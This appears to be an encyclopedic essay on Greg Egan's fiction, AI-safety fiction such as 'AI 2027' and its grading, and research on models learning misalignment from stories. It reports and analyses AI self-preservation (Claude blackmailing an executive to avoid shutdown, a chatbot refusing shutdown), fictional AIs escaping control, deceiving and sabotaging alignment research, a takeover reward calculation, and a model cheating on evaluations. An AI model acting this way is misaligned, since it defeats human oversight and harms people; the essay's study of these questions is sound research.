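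Another commenter in the thread took a more technical reason for doubt from computer science. Most experts believe that for some problems a program can quickly check a proposed answer, but no program can always find one quickly (P ≠ NP). For some other tasks, programmers are already close to the best possible method. One example is calculating the determinant, a number derived from a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The usual method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and the best known about *n*<sup>2.4</sup>, and no method can take fewer than about *n*<sup>2</sup>, because it has to read every entry. Ignoring constant factors, a table with 1,000 rows would take a billion steps with the usual method, 16 million with the best known and at least one million with any method, so even a superintelligence could make the best known method only about 16 times faster.

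An AI that kept rewriting its own software would run into limits like these. Other commenters answered that a good approximate solution is often enough, and that the skills in which people still outperformed machines leave plenty of room for improvement. Nobody has shown that humans are close to the best possible at negotiating or planning a campaign.

We also can't infer from universality what an AI would want. Divorcing parents may understand each other perfectly and still both want the children at Christmas. Egan's premise would at least give overseers some hope of finding a goal conflict, since they could in principle follow the AI's plans. But in practice they may run out of time before they make any progress, like Daniel's linguists in "Crystal Nights".

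According to the same thread, Egan argued in 2008, in comments on another of Blackford's posts, roughly that people could use software to keep up with AI. The reader who reported this complained that Egan was assuming people would somehow always have the right mindless tools to match any AI. Wijk and colleagues did have a tool for reading the records of the Hugging Face attack, but it tended to generate excuses for the attackers.

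### The argument on John Baez's blog

In 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez was deciding how to make himself useful. Yudkowsky had told him in an interview that millions of bright people already worked on the environment, so Baez would add more by working on AI. Baez chose an environmental project of his own and discussed the decision on his blog. A commenter there, whom LessWrong's readers presumed to be Egan, called disaster from badly designed AI "immensely unlikely" and found it "just laughable" that the people predicting it should tell altruists how to spend their time and money.

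When a LessWrong member asked Egan what he would do with $100,000 for charity, he said he would spend a week or two looking for a promising project in tropical medicine. If he found none, he would give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières. He expected AI research to bring some benefits in the long run, but thought $100,000 would make almost no difference to them.

Yudkowsky replied on Baez's blog that he put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out easily above 10%. If someone could show they were under 1%, he said, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers. A LessWrong reader asked for calculations to support even the 1%. Another reader listed the steps: people would eventually write a program as intelligent as themselves that could modify itself, it would improve beyond their ability to predict it, and it would then be able to escape and to kill everyone.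 He estimated the probability of each step by feel, and couldn't imagine a rational person putting the combined probability below 12%, provided civilisation lasted long enough.

Someone else wondered whether Egan understood that a small yearly chance can grow into near certainty over time. If the risk is 1% a year and each year is independent, the chance of disaster within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. But the years may not be independent. Inventors have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and their chances have not improved, because every attempt fails for the same physical reason. If some equally permanent fact rules out runaway AI, the risk doesn't accumulate. Egan's confidence is reasonable if he knows of such a fact, but universality isn't one, because it doesn't limit how fast AIs can run or how many there can be.

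### "Zendegi"

Egan had already put some of these people into a novel. In *Zendegi* (2010), Nate Caplan asks Nasim, a scientist, to make him the first person she copies into software. He tells her that his IQ is 160 and that he can pay her half a million dollars at once. His blog, Overpowering Falsehood, is plainly modelled on Overcoming Bias. The novel also has a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which resembles the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The Project plans to build an AI that will design a better AI, and so on, until a godlike being emerges within weeks or even hours. A billionaire gives it his fortune in the hope of becoming immortal. He dies, and the Project turns his five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

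The satire works as a warning to donors, because people who expect a god to repay them are easy to cheat. Egan had made a similar joke about flattering transhumanists in "Crystal Nights". But the Project's failure can't show that its idea is wrong, since Egan decided that it would fail, and a charity can waste its money even when its cause is sound.

A reviewer quoted in the LessWrong post found the satire rather feeble, because Egan was too nice to be cruel and not good enough at mimicry to mock people well. The same reviewer thought it ironic that Egan ridiculed his biggest fan. Another reader was puzzled that the novel treats copying brains into software as morally dangerous but also makes fun of people who worry about dangerous AI. This reader suspected that Egan would agree with those people about a great deal if he met them.

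The two attitudes are compatible, because Egan worries that people will make conscious software suffer. He told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that he was fairly sure such software would exist in his lifetime. In the same interview, he said that much science fiction leans towards alarm and disaster, and that nobody should treat it as a substitute for "an informed debate on the facts". Yudkowsky later made much the same complaint about people who cite *The Terminator*.

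### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon", published in *Asimov's* in early 2024. Someone has destroyed a vault of a hundred frozen heads in an old Colorado mine. The dead had hoped that future doctors would revive them. Beth, the local sheriff, learns that many of them had won their places in a lottery for the terminally ill, run by Optimized Giving, a charity that worries about humanity's distant future. She comes to suspect that the winners earned their places by carrying out murders for organised criminals. She and a colleague at the FBI eventually catch the charity with help from an AI assistant that her deputy adores.

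Zack M. Davis reviewed the story on LessWrong, in *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, as a member of the culture it attacks. The story's charity, Optimized Giving, parodies longtermism, the branch of effective altruism that gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. Davis concedes that the movement deserves satire and that many of the details are accurate. A professor in the story explains that the charity equates any delay in colonising space with murdering everyone who will never be born as a result, and Davis recognises this as a somewhat unkind summary of a real paper by Bostrom. He takes the story's murders as a comment on people who think that good ends justify bad means, and notes that real effective altruist organisations accepted money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency business turned out to be a huge fraud.

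Davis also credits Egan with one substantive argument. Beth compares believers who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who imagines beating the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. He accepts that it would be surprising if a charity today could steer the distant future, and that nobody should believe that it can just because the stakes sound enormous.

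Davis's main complaint is that Egan dismisses ideas without answering them. The narrator describes AI takeover, along with two other ideas, as "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction". Davis replies that a claim doesn't become false because novelists have used it. He is right. The narrator makes the reverse of the mistake of generalizing from fictional evidence, by treating invented takeovers as evidence against a real one. Davis allows that satire may be the wrong place for detailed counterarguments, and he objects only if Egan wants to persuade readers that the ideas don't deserve consideration.

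Davis is most puzzled by the ending, in which Beth mocks "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", where "they" refers to computers. He infers that she speaks for Egan, which is plausible though not certain. Yet Egan has written several novels in which software minds carry out engineering on an astronomical scale. The citizens of *Diaspora* run 800 times faster than people with bodies, and Davis points out that they could surely have destroyed those people if they had been less peaceful. He also names prominent academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures make it hard to dismiss the idea as a cult's delusion, though they don't prove that the risk is real.

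Egan could answer that his powerful software minds are never qualitatively better than people. Davis mentions that a passage in *Schild's Ladder* (2002) refers to a fictional finding that nothing lies above human-like general intelligence except more speed and memory. A commenter on the earlier LessWrong post had noticed that throughout Egan's fiction, minds can differ from ours in countless ways but none is really higher. However, Davis's argument depends only on a fast mind whose goals conflict with ours, and Egan has written about such minds.

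Neither Egan nor Davis seems to expect the quarrel to end. When someone on Twitter found it funny that the LessWrong crowd likes Egan's books, he replied that some of them still prefer the early ones, which "predate the cult" and so don't mock it. Davis admits that he treasures the early novels more, but says this is because he can't follow the physics in the later ones.

### Since 2024

Davis thought the sheriff's assistant was slightly beyond what language models could do in 2024, and he read much of the story as a rebuke to people who were too impressed by ChatGPT. Egan doesn't seem to have become more impressed since. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, last revised in September 2025, he asks readers not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" for his opinion, but a writer with a public e-mail address might well ask this regardless of his views on AI risk.

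The joke at the end of "Death and the Gorgon" depends on computers being barely competent, and it was less funny by 2026, when models could complete coding tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. The universality argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on machines staying weak. It would be open to serious doubt if an AI produced a theory that made reliable predictions but that the best physicists could not understand, even after decades of studying all the AI's notes.

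## How people in AI safety have used fiction

Many people in AI safety read Egan for pleasure, as Davis does. When they have wanted a story for a practical purpose, such as recruiting people or presenting a forecast, they have usually written one themselves.

### Recruitment

Max Harms, whose novel *Crystal Society* puts several rival minds in one robot, published an essay on the power of fiction in 2025, on the day his next novel came out. He reports that several people in AI safety credit *Crystal Society* with alerting them to the risks, though he is not a neutral source. One reader commented that the *Crystal* trilogy was a major reason for their own concern. They said it had clarified a few ideas about kinds of intelligence, and that they went on to read Bostrom.

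Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* drew in better-known people. Harms lists Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász among the AI researchers for whom it was central. Another commenter remembers a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, where some guests were looking for questions that would split the group in half. The first that did was whether people were there because of the story.

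Harms writes that the story arguably did more for the rationalist community than the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, but he says in a footnote that he is sceptical of this. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and when people tell him how they got involved, he notices no clear tendency towards fiction or nonfiction.

Such testimony comes from readers who went on to work in AI safety, and it leaves out those who read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and chose other careers. It also can't separate a book's effect from the traits that led someone to read it. Harms wonders whether some inborn disposition gave him both his love of *Dune* and his interest in transhumanism.

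He does offer reasons to expect fiction to persuade. Readers argue less with a character than with an essayist, and a thriller can hold their attention for 300 pages. He has talked to many laypeople who finished *AI 2027* but would never have read a technical paper half as long.

Harms concedes that nearly all of this works just as well for falsehoods. He once told a high-status stranger at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, because he had read it in a science fiction novel years earlier and believed it. He advises authors to draw attention to the points they are unsure about, so that readers can think for themselves before the plot supplies an answer. However, the experiments with false facts give little reason to expect such warnings to help much.

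### Practice in imagining detail

The first aim of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check that abstract views about the future, especially theories of how AI might cause extinction and proposals for avoiding it, have plausible concrete versions. Without such a check, a person can believe for years that governments will agree to ban dangerous AI and never imagine the meeting where they do it.

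In a vignettes workshop, participants keep revising a draft until readers stop objecting to its realism. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, gave examples of the comments he wanted. A reader might ask whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build AI agents. According to the LessWrong invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, people needed neither literary merit nor realistic views, and could come just to criticise.

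Critiquing vignettes is a good way to find missing steps in a story but a worse way to estimate how likely the story is. Critics can run out of objections to a plot that still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. They may also share the author's blind spots if they come from the same small community, and they can stop objecting because they are tired. AI Impacts, which had run two small workshops by October 2021, acknowledges that it had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, so the share of its vignettes that end in disaster can't be used to estimate the odds of one.

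### Explanation and persuasion

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who follows machine learning closely, wrote the story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) for people who thought an AI takeover would need technology from the distant future. He set out to use only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scaling them up, hoping to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", or make familiar research seem strange again. According to *Clippy²*, a post on the forum Scanalyst, the story is set after an earlier incident has alerted the world to the danger and an international agreement has laid down rules, but competition keeps the research going.

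The AI in the story reasons its way into trouble. It considers that it might be the sort of AI that takes over the world, in which case its reward could be almost unlimited. Suppose that ordinary work earns it 100 points and a takeover would earn a trillion. Even if it gives the takeover only one chance in a billion, the expected reward is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1,000 points,

ten times what it gets for doing its job. One reader compared this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The calculation works only for an agent that multiplies rewards by probabilities and has no upper limit on what it can earn.

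Gwern's page at first shows the story as plain text. Links from the jargon to real research appear at the end, or when the reader turns off a setting. A reader who thought the jargon was made up then discovers that much of it is real. Readers can therefore check the individual techniques, which few novels allow, but real papers on twenty techniques don't show that the techniques would combine as the plot requires. One reader asked why slightly less advanced models in the same world hadn't already taken over, and thought that at least one of the references did nothing to explain events.

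Other takeover stories are vaguer about the crucial stage. Aegeus, commenting on one on the Alignment Forum, complained that it jumped straight to an AI that can reshape reality at will, and that this was the third time an author had done this. Aegeus guessed that authors avoid describing a specific escape route because readers may decide that they wouldn't fall for it and miss the general point that there are routes nobody has thought of. But if the author leaves the route out, readers have to take the escape on trust.

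In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell, step by step, the story of Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable hides its intentions, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend on Sable for treatment while it builds the machinery to do without them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't present these events as a forecast. They compare the situation to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you.

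This comparison means that an objection to the virus alone doesn't refute the book's conclusion. It also means that the virus gives readers no reason to believe that conclusion, which depends on whether engineers will build something that much stronger than us and fail to control what it wants. Readers frightened by the chapter can find the reasons in the rest of the book.

Some organisations pay for happier stories. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* argues that there are many dystopias but few positive visions of the future, and the institute has run a worldbuilding competition to encourage hopeful ones. For Stanford HAI's *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025), 11 filmmakers and AI researchers spent a day and a half turning research papers into scenes. Every scene had to include an AI, but none could be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is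 a person. These rules could well produce fresher films, but promising a hopeful ending fixes a story's outcome in advance just as much as promising an apocalypse does.

### Building "AI 2027"

In 2021, the year of the vignettes workshop, Daniel Kokotajlo also published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo got it all right and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. His record is impressive, though many people make predictions and we hear about the ones who do well.

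Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, then left and founded the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with a panel of changing statistics beside the text. In *50*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described how they made it. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

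In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to speed up AI research. China steals the company's best model in early 2027. The AIs take over all coding and then improve themselves, and by about the end of the year they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks a memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they vote to continue, the AIs gradually come to run everything, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer method, and are lucky that it works.

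The authors thought the first ending more likely. They also tried to write one in which people slowed down long enough to be confident of success, but they couldn't devise international politics for it that seemed realistic. Lifland considers this failure a valuable result. The Vignettes Project was meant to reveal such difficulties, though this one may reflect the limits of the authors' imagination as much as the world.

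Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. For the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, they chose the answer they thought most likely. For smaller questions, every specific answer was improbable, so they had to choose an improbable one. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they assigned to the AIs.

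Choosing the likeliest event every month would also have made the story too quiet. Lifland imagines a startling event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always takes the safer bet will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at some point in three years is

1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup> ≈ 67%.

If five such events were independent, the chance that none would happen in three years would be only 0.4%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, although each addition would have been easy for critics to mock. This complicates the advice to prefer boring hypotheses, because a future with no surprises deserves doubt as well as any particular surprise.

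### Grading the forecast

*AI 2027* differs from most novels in containing many numbers and dates that can be checked against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimates that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

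| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | by October (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

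The SWE-bench prediction was far too high. The best score rose 2.5 points from 72%, while in the story it rose 13. But an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed those problems and solved all the others would score about 84%, just below the score in the story.

The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. The authors think direct averaging gives that category too much weight, so they average within each category first. They chose this method even though they were grading their own work and it gives a lower result.

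To turn the pace into a date, count from April 2025. In the story the AIs take over coding about 21 months later and reach superintelligence after 33. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's own median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

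Results for 2026 are incomplete and mixed so far. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation that year. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year, and Bloomberg reported that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, OpenAI's revenue has passed the story's figure with three months left in the year, but the valuation it is seeking is still well below the story's.

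It may not be possible to grade the forecast for the length of coding tasks AI can complete by the end of the year. One version of the authors' model implies that by December AI should complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol even at 50% reliability, partly because the AI cheated.

### Objections to the method

The weakest part of *AI 2027* was the mathematical model of when AI would automate coding. In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who wrote about the falling apple, published a long critique of it. In one version of the model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for all the doublings that will ever happen is

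*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI can do tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. This is worrying because the forecast barely depends on what AI can do today. One argument for a curve of this general shape is that a person who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one, but this does little to justify the figure of 10%.

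The authors have conceded some of the criticism. In their grading, they admit that a graph they had shared contained an error. The measured trend in the length of coding tasks is at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve, but 104% of the pace of a central curve from the model. They released a revised model in December 2025.

Lifland gives a more interesting reply when he describes how the team worked. They made few changes to the story after running the model, because moving the main events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The model helped them space out the milestones, but he says they used it mostly to explain their reasoning, not to produce the plot. The story's date roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly had to train it for those. Refuting the model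 therefore doesn't refute the date, but it leaves the date resting on an experienced forecaster's intuition, with less mathematics behind it than readers of the appendices probably assumed.

Another dispute concerns uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, a category that scored very low. A reader of the grading objected that there is little good data, since nearly all of it, except for one METR trial, comes from people's own impressions, and individual estimates in one company's report ranged from 30% to 700%. AI Futures Project agreed that it would like better estimates. The team had started from too high a figure because it wrote the story before METR published its trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. One of the graders, replying to a blogger at Second Thoughts, attributed most of the low score to the team's revision of that starting figure.

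Unlike its numbers, much of the prose in *AI 2027* is too vague to be proved wrong. The story says that companies "frequently" update their models, and the authors counted this as correct. A reader who had imagined retraining every day or week gave it a B or B minus. The same reader asked how the authors could grade OpenBrain's lead when they did not say which real company was ahead.

The main limitation of the authors' grading is that it doesn't cover the events that made the story famous, in which AIs sabotage alignment research in 2027 and kill people in 2030. A good score for 2025 supports the authors' view of the speed of progress, but it is almost no evidence about whether those later events will happen, because someone who expects AI to improve quickly and remain under control could also have predicted $18 billion in revenue for 2025. When Kokotajlo and Lifland launched the story,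 they wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality", which is a weaker claim than their critics sometimes suppose they made.

### Presidents at the cinema

According to Harms, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in the summer of 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan ordered a national security review and learned that the problem was "much worse than you think". The Defense Department then revised its policies, and the first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed.

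If this is how it happened, Reagan used the film well. He didn't have to believe its plot, because he only needed a question from it, which people with access to the real computers answered. Other films' influence on him is less reassuring. In *Murder in the Air* (1940) he played the lead in a story about a ray that brings down aircraft. Harms suggests that this may have encouraged his administration's plan to shoot down missiles with lasers, but allows that Reagan may have supported the plan on its merits. Reagan apparently liked *The Day the Earth Stood Still* so much that he repeatedly told Colin Powell, and also told Mikhail Gorbachev, that an alien invasion would bring peace between the United States and the Soviet Union.

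Harms says only that Joe Biden reportedly grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*. This is weaker evidence of fiction's influence than the Reagan story, because it describes a worry rather than a policy, and Biden also had advisers telling him about AI. A commenter adds that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the pandemic, ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*. People have more reason to remember and retell such anecdotes when the film's warning proved useful than when a bad film led an official to waste time.

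### "Crystal Nights" on the forums

People in AI safety have done surprisingly little with Egan's "Crystal Nights", considering how well it fits the subject. On LessWrong, somebody quoted Julie's joke that the modern version of Pascal's Wager is "sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible" in case one of them becomes God. Most of the replies were about whether describing the story would spoil it. Readers there also called Egan's story a mirror image of Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", in which humans are the fast minds inside the computer. When Alicorn (2019) turned Yudkowsky's piece into a longer story, a commenter recommended reading it with "Crystal Nights", which tells a similar story from the other side.

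One LessWrong reader did find an argument in it. Daniel's team gives Sapphire a painted backdrop of stars to help the Phites arrive at the right ideas about the Sun and motion. The reader pointed out that if a world's sun is only an image projected on a dome, its planet doesn't go round it. The Phites would have to reason badly about their own world to reach the conclusion that is correct in Daniel's. If a maker rewards creatures for the answers he expects, they may learn to guess what he wants to hear instead of doing good science or reporting honestly.

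Nobody in these exchanges used the story to argue for or against a claim about AI risk. The science fiction reviewers at Vector debated it much more thoroughly, in 29 comments, but focused mostly on the Phites' suffering and whether Daniel was believable. The forums may have neglected the story because they already had Yudkowsky's version, which states its moral explicitly. Egan's story is also sympathetic to the creatures that escape, which makes it awkward for people who want to contain such creatures.

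### Did the fears come from the stories?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has dismissed many predictions of doom as science fiction. A LessWrong member went further, arguing that most believers in AI doom had arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and "Friendship Is Optimal", and that much of the forum's writing on the subject was fan fiction. In the member's view, these writers had made the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, so it was reasonable to believe that the classic AI risk almost certainly doesn't exist.

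Another member replied that the charge seemed "pretty clearly false". Someone else who fears disaster wrote that they read little fiction and had decided never to read Yudkowsky's novel, for this reason. The critic then narrowed the charge, saying that many non-experts on the forum may be relying on fictional models without realising it.

The broad charge confuses how people came to a belief with whether it is true. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* was about atomic bombs. In a passage Harms quotes, the physicist Leo Szilard said that the book impressed him greatly but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". When Ernest Rutherford declared in 1933 that getting useful energy from atoms was hopeless, Szilard remembered the book and set out to prove him wrong. Nine years later there was a working chain reaction. Rutherford could have correctly complained that Szilard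 got the idea from a novel, but he would still have been wrong about atomic energy.

The narrower charge is more plausible, and Harms's mistake about Disney World shows how it could be true. A person who first met the subject in "Friendship Is Optimal" may keep assuming that there will be one AI with one fixed goal, long after forgetting where the assumption came from. Szilard had to replace Wells's invented physics with real physics before anything would work. Someone worried about AI can't test assumptions on a machine that doesn't exist yet, and has to seek correction from people who never liked the story.

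## AI systems that learn from stories about AI

Developers train language models on more stories about artificial minds than any person could read. Some researchers worry that a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behaves that way. Text about misaligned AI, including novels and essays that warn of dangerous machines, could then make a model trained on it less aligned. These researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

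### Playing the part

A language model that predicts the next line of a novel has to learn what each character is likely to say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, one account of how a chatbot gets its own character. On this account, the language model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

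A conversation can still draw the model into a different role. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot in something like a love triangle that starts to play the rejected lover. In the same way, a chatbot whose situation resembles a story about a threatened machine may play the machine that attacks people to protect itself. It can do this without believing that it is in a story.

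The model also has to connect what it has read about AI to itself. An experiment described in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests it can. Researchers trained a model on separate statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated which training passages most affected particular answers. In one answer, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down because it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the most influential passage was a scene from Clarke's *2010* in which HAL, counting down to a launch, says he is sorry the crew can't stay. The second most influential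 was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. For a much smaller model, the top passages only shared a few words with the answer, such as one about an Israeli coalition that had "no right to continue existing".

These results fit the idea that larger models imitate at a more abstract level, but they don't show that the chatbot would have agreed to be shut down if nobody had written about HAL. Grosse and his colleagues could search only part of the training text, they studied models before their assistant training, and their method only roughly approximates the effect of adding a passage. The passage about the man in the desert also suggests that a model could learn to plead for its life from stories about people.

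The clearest case in a real system involved a research paper rather than fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic noticed while training its Claude 4 models that they sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's research papers. Anthropic thought this had probably happened because the training text included transcripts from the paper's experiment. Alexander Turner, who studies the subject at Google DeepMind, calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is likely real.

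### Four versions of one model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch on different text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first got ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and filled the gap with repeats of the remaining text. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus documents written by other models about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth's.

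The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. About two-thirds of the questions came from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the added documents described similar situations. The rest came from a textbook, and no added documents covered them, so these held-out questions show whether what the model learned carried over to new situations.

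The team then trained all the models further on the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows how the models did on the article questions after this training, when the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The fifth row comes from an additional model.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after further training |
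|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Misaligned examples added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 60% | 42% |

The aligned examples helped by far the most. They reduced misaligned choices on questions they didn't cover, and most of the benefit lasted through further training. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. After further training, the model that had seen them made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier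 for later training to target, as some earlier research has found.

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The rise from 45% to 51% may therefore mean that the model lost a slight tendency towards good behaviour without gaining one towards bad behaviour. The team had the resources for only one training run for each mix, and a second run might have produced figures that differed by a few points.

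Bad examples did much more harm when they came late in training. The model in the last row clearly preferred the misaligned action, even on held-out questions, and further training did not bring it back to the level of the unfiltered model. The effect of early examples probably fades as a model trains on other text, while late examples may still influence it.

These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000, but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It removed 9.3% of the main training text. One flagged document is largely an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a podcast guest's remark that humans would fight any equally intelligent species until one side lost. The fall from 45% to 31% could therefore come from removing novels,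 research papers, news, or all the text from which the model could learn what an AI is.

The team tested fiction separately, using stories made by adding kindly AIs to old books, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the aligned documents, perhaps because most of their text was plot and scenery, or because the aligned documents resembled the test so closely.

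The test also measures a small model's answers to a questionnaire, which may differ from what a capable model would do with access to a company's e-mail account.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic gave its models control of the e-mail of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The messages showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to take the model offline and suggested that he was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* that Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios when its goals or existence were threatened.

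Other companies' models behaved similarly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's original account, where the company reported finding at least some willingness to do harm in models from every major provider it tested. At the time, it knew of no such case outside a test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible explanations for what Claude had done. The training meant to make it helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Something it learned in training for other skills might have carried over badly. Or its safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in the tests Claude was acting on its own with e-mail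 and other tools.

They now think the third explanation is largely right. Part of the evidence is a related test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They infer that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. But the result would look the same if safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves and little about how anyone else does. The test therefore supports the idea that safety training left a gap, but it doesn't show whether stories filled it.

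The researchers also changed the model's expectations directly. They took a model that had been through only the first stage of training and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail and the later training stayed the same. Training on a much larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

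In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to a set of documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of these stories are about ordinary events, such as a difficult conversation. The narration describes how the AI handles self-criticism or stays calm, so the stories give the model the character's reasons as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that including the reasons matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Still, the reasons may partly explain why their stories worked better than the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, although the models and tests were also different.

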